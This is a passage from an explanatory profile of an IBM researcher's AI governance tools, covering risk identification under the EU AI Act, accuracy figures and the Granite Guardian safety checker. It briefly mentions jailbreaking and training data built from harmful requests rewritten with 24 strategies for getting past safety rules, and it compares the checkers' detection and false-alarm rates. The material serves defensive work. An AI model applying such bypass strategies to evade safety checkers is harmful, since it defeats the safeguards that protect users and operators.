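2. The model uses these five features to estimate the system's category under the EU AI Act. In Salwala, *Risk categorization*, the result for this example was "Limited or Low Risk".
3. The user chooses a risk list, and the model selects the entries that seem to apply. IBM's *Risk identification* shows how to do this with lists from IBM, NIST, MIT and others. Hallucination would be a plausible choice here, because an agent might pass on a false summary of a claim.
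4. The tool looks up related entries in other lists, such as NIST's "confabulation". Each link records how closely the two entries match, since one may be broader than the other.
5. The tool retrieves tests and mitigations linked to the risk. A mitigation can be software that checks each answer or an action for staff to take.

The user reviews the model's choices, which is necessary because its reasoning can be poor even when its answer looks sensible. For the customer-support system, the model cited a passage of the AI Act on credit scoring, then explained that the passage did not apply. Salwala's other example was a system that assesses students and decides whether they qualify for loans. The model rated it "High Risk" but cited only the rules on education, leaving out those on credit scoring, which were relevant. A company that relied on this answer might overlook some of its legal duties.

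The examples that users give the model can also influence which risks it selects. IBM's guide includes a sample answer for a medical chatbot that lists 12 risks from the Atlas, including incomplete advice and data bias but not hallucination. *Risk Atlas Nexus* (Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes almost the same chatbot with risks from NIST's list, including confabulation, NIST's term for hallucination.

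Daly was first author of the Usage Governance Advisor paper, which has some of the best evidence on how often such tools make mistakes. The system drafts answers to the questionnaires that companies complete before using an AI model. Daly and colleagues tested it on 42 uses invented by a language model, with answers that people had checked:

| Type of question | No examples | With worked examples | User chooses from suggestions |
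|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 40% | 73% | 91.5% |
| Yes or no | 60% | 81% | not tested |
| Free text | 73% | 81% | 90.5% |

The figures in the last column apply only if the user always chooses correctly, because a set of suggestions counted as correct if it included the right answer and no more than two others. A busy user might accept the first suggestion, a problem the Atlas lists as over-reliance. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system will handle personal information, the draft answer was wrong about one time in five.

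There is less evidence on whether Risk Atlas Nexus helps companies find risks they would otherwise miss. Vejsbjerg and colleagues, including Daly, reported more than 5,700 visits to the online demonstration and positive but informal feedback. They also reported strong interest from customers after IBM tried the tool with one of its main products.

### The connection with Trinity

The tools link several risk lists through an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and the relationships between them. Daly's group based theirs partly on the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), from the ADAPT research centre at Trinity, where Daly earned her doctorate. The ADAPT researchers drew on the EU AI Act and international standards to create a common way of describing an AI system, its risks and the measures that control them.

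AI Ireland's *Responsible AI in Practice*, the page for a January 2026 podcast with Daly, refers to an ontology called "Arrow" that her team used in a collaboration with ADAPT. This is almost certainly AIRO, since the names sound alike and both IBM's papers and AIRO's creators, Golpayegani and colleagues, name AIRO as the ontology IBM used.

It is less clear how closely the two groups worked together. Golpayegani and colleagues describe IBM as reusing AIRO, which is public, and the main papers on IBM's tools have only IBM authors. ADAPT's work also reached IBM through Nokia Bell Labs. The five features in the first step above come from an ADAPT method for deciding whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act. Nokia Bell Labs researchers used them in their own method, which IBM then built into its tool.

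### Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian is a family of IBM models that check the prompts and responses of other language models. A company can use one to block a harmful message before it reaches a chatbot, or to stop a bad answer before it reaches a customer. The first versions covered three kinds of problem:

- **Harmful content** includes social bias, violence, profanity, sexual content and unethical behaviour, in either a prompt or a response.
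- **Jailbreaking** is an attempt to get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- **Retrieval failures** occur when a model answers using documents it has looked up. The documents may be irrelevant, the answer may not address the question, or it may make claims that the documents do not support.

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an unsupported claim. A document states that Jonas Mekas first showed the film *Eat* on 16 July 1964 and that he was born on 24 December 1922. The answer gives his birth date as the date of the screening. A checker that looked only for offensive language would miss this error.

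Granite Guardian receives the text with a definition of the risk, then answers "Yes" or "No". It also estimates the probability of the risk from the likelihood it gave each answer:

- probability of risk = likelihood of "Yes" / (likelihood of "Yes" + likelihood of "No")

If "Yes" has a likelihood of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the probability is 0.75. A company can choose the probability at which it blocks a message. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

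To train the models, Padhi and colleagues collected 7,000 prompt-response pairs, each labelled by three people. They then used an early version of Granite Guardian to find 1,000 more cases where its predictions were uncertain, and had people label those too. The report lists 18 annotators, all in the United States, so the labels may partly reflect American views of what is offensive.

The researchers also used language models to write training examples. To reduce false alarms, they included harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "smash" a tennis ball. Other examples were harmful requests rewritten with 24 strategies for getting past safety rules. As examples of retrieval failures, they generated plausible but wrong answers to questions about a document.

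They compared the models with Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma on public collections of harmful and harmless text. These are the results for the larger Granite Guardian model and the rival from each family with the highest AUC:

| Model | AUC | Harmful items caught | Flagged items that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 8B | 0.871 | 73.5% | 78.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.841 | 62.7% | 85.2% |
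| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.772 | 29.5% | 84.9% |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a random harmful item a higher risk score than a random harmless one. Granite Guardian had the best overall score and caught the most harm of these three, but it raised more false alarms than Llama Guard 2. The comparison put ShieldGemma at a disadvantage because the researchers set it to check only for "dangerous content", while the tests covered many other harms. Granite Guardian's AUC was 0.854 on tests for unsupported claims.

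At a setting that wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless items, the larger model caught 68% of harmful ones. If 100 out of 10,000 messages were harmful, it would catch 68 of them but also flag 990 harmless ones, so most of its warnings would be false.

IBM later reduced the 8B model to a 5B version that ran 1.4 times as fast without losing accuracy. It ranked third on GuardBench, a test of safety checkers, according to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. Version 4.1 can also check for hallucinations when an AI agent uses other software, and it lets users write their own criteria. IBM's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* reports an F1 of 0.79 on safety tests and describes the model as competitive with earlier releases. The 2024 model scored 0.758, but the tests may differ.

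Daly is one of 22 authors of the 2025 conference paper on Granite Guardian. The 2024 report names five other people as equal main contributors and does not specify what she did.

### Judging, correcting and steering answers

A company may also want to check qualities that have no standard test, such as whether a chatbot's reply is clear or polite. It can have a second language model judge the replies. EvalAssist, a web tool that Daly worked on, helps people write and refine the criteria for that judge. If the judge rates a curt reply as polite, for example, the user can define politeness more precisely and try again.

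In user studies, AI practitioners pointed out a risk of circularity, in which a model helps create the criteria used to judge it and may then score well because those criteria suit its usual output. In response, Santillán Cooper, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) added a tool that generates test cases, described in *Synthetic Data for Evaluation*. Users can base the cases on real documents, vary the kinds of people they represent and look for unusual situations. This gives people more control over the test, but a language model still writes the cases, so some circularity may remain.

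Long answers are hard to judge because they can mix true and false claims. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), including Daly, introduced FactReasoner, which splits an answer into individual claims and retrieves evidence for each. It works out which evidence supports or contradicts each claim, then calculates the probability that the claim is supported. It often did better than methods that simply ask a language model to check the facts. Its results still depend on the evidence it finds, so a false claim may look well supported if the sources repeat it.

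FactCorrector uses this kind of feedback to rewrite an answer without retraining the model. To test it, Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of answers with deliberate errors and known corrections. The method made answers significantly more accurate while keeping them relevant. Daly is the last of the paper's nine authors.

AI Steerability 360 is for developers who want to change how a model behaves more generally. The toolkit is designed for language models, unlike her earlier feedback rules. Developers can intervene in four places: the prompt, the model's weights or structure, its internal activity while it runs, and the way it chooses each word. They can also combine methods and compare the results.

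Changing the prompt is the easiest method, but it has limits. In a 2025 paper, Miehling, Desmond, Daly and colleagues measured how far prompts could move models toward different personas. Many models were hard to shift because they started with a strong leaning, and some moved more easily in one direction than the other.

### Current role and public views

Daly is a Senior Technical Staff Member and research manager, and already held both titles in 2023. She has also been an IBM Master Inventor and vice-chair of the Royal Irish Academy's Committee on Engineering and Computer Science, according to a talk announcement by Quercia, *Building an Ecosystem for Responsible, Trustworthy Governance of AI Solutions*. She and Michael Hind of IBM have worked with Nuno Moniz of the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab on governing and auditing language models.

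In a March 2026 ELLIS profile, Daly said that "responsible AI doesn't have to be an optional compliance burden that slows development". She argued that technologists who worked on these problems could innovate quickly while protecting businesses and people. On the AI Ireland podcast, she advised companies to start small, try risk assessments and use existing safeguards. She also wanted them to turn written policies into tools that developers use as they work.

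The best argument for her view is that much of the delay comes from administration. Developers have to fill in questionnaires, find suitable tests and explain the results to colleagues who approve the system. Software that drafts the answers and suggests tests could save them time, and finding a problem early is usually cheaper than redesigning a finished product. However, the evaluations of Usage Governance Advisor measured accuracy rather than time saved.

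AI Ireland's page also cites a survey in which companies with the best ethical AI practices gained substantial benefits from using AI. The survey came from IBM's Institute for Business Value, and IBM sells AI governance software. Even if the link is real, successful companies may have more money to spend on ethics.

A serious objection is that acting responsibly sometimes means delaying or cancelling a product. For a model with untested limitations, Daly and colleagues advise contacting its developer, adding safeguards, testing it again and reconsidering its use if the results are still poor. Better tools can shorten this process, but a competitor that skips it may still launch first. Laws can reduce that advantage by requiring every company to make similar checks, but they also bring costs. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to make the rules simpler to apply.
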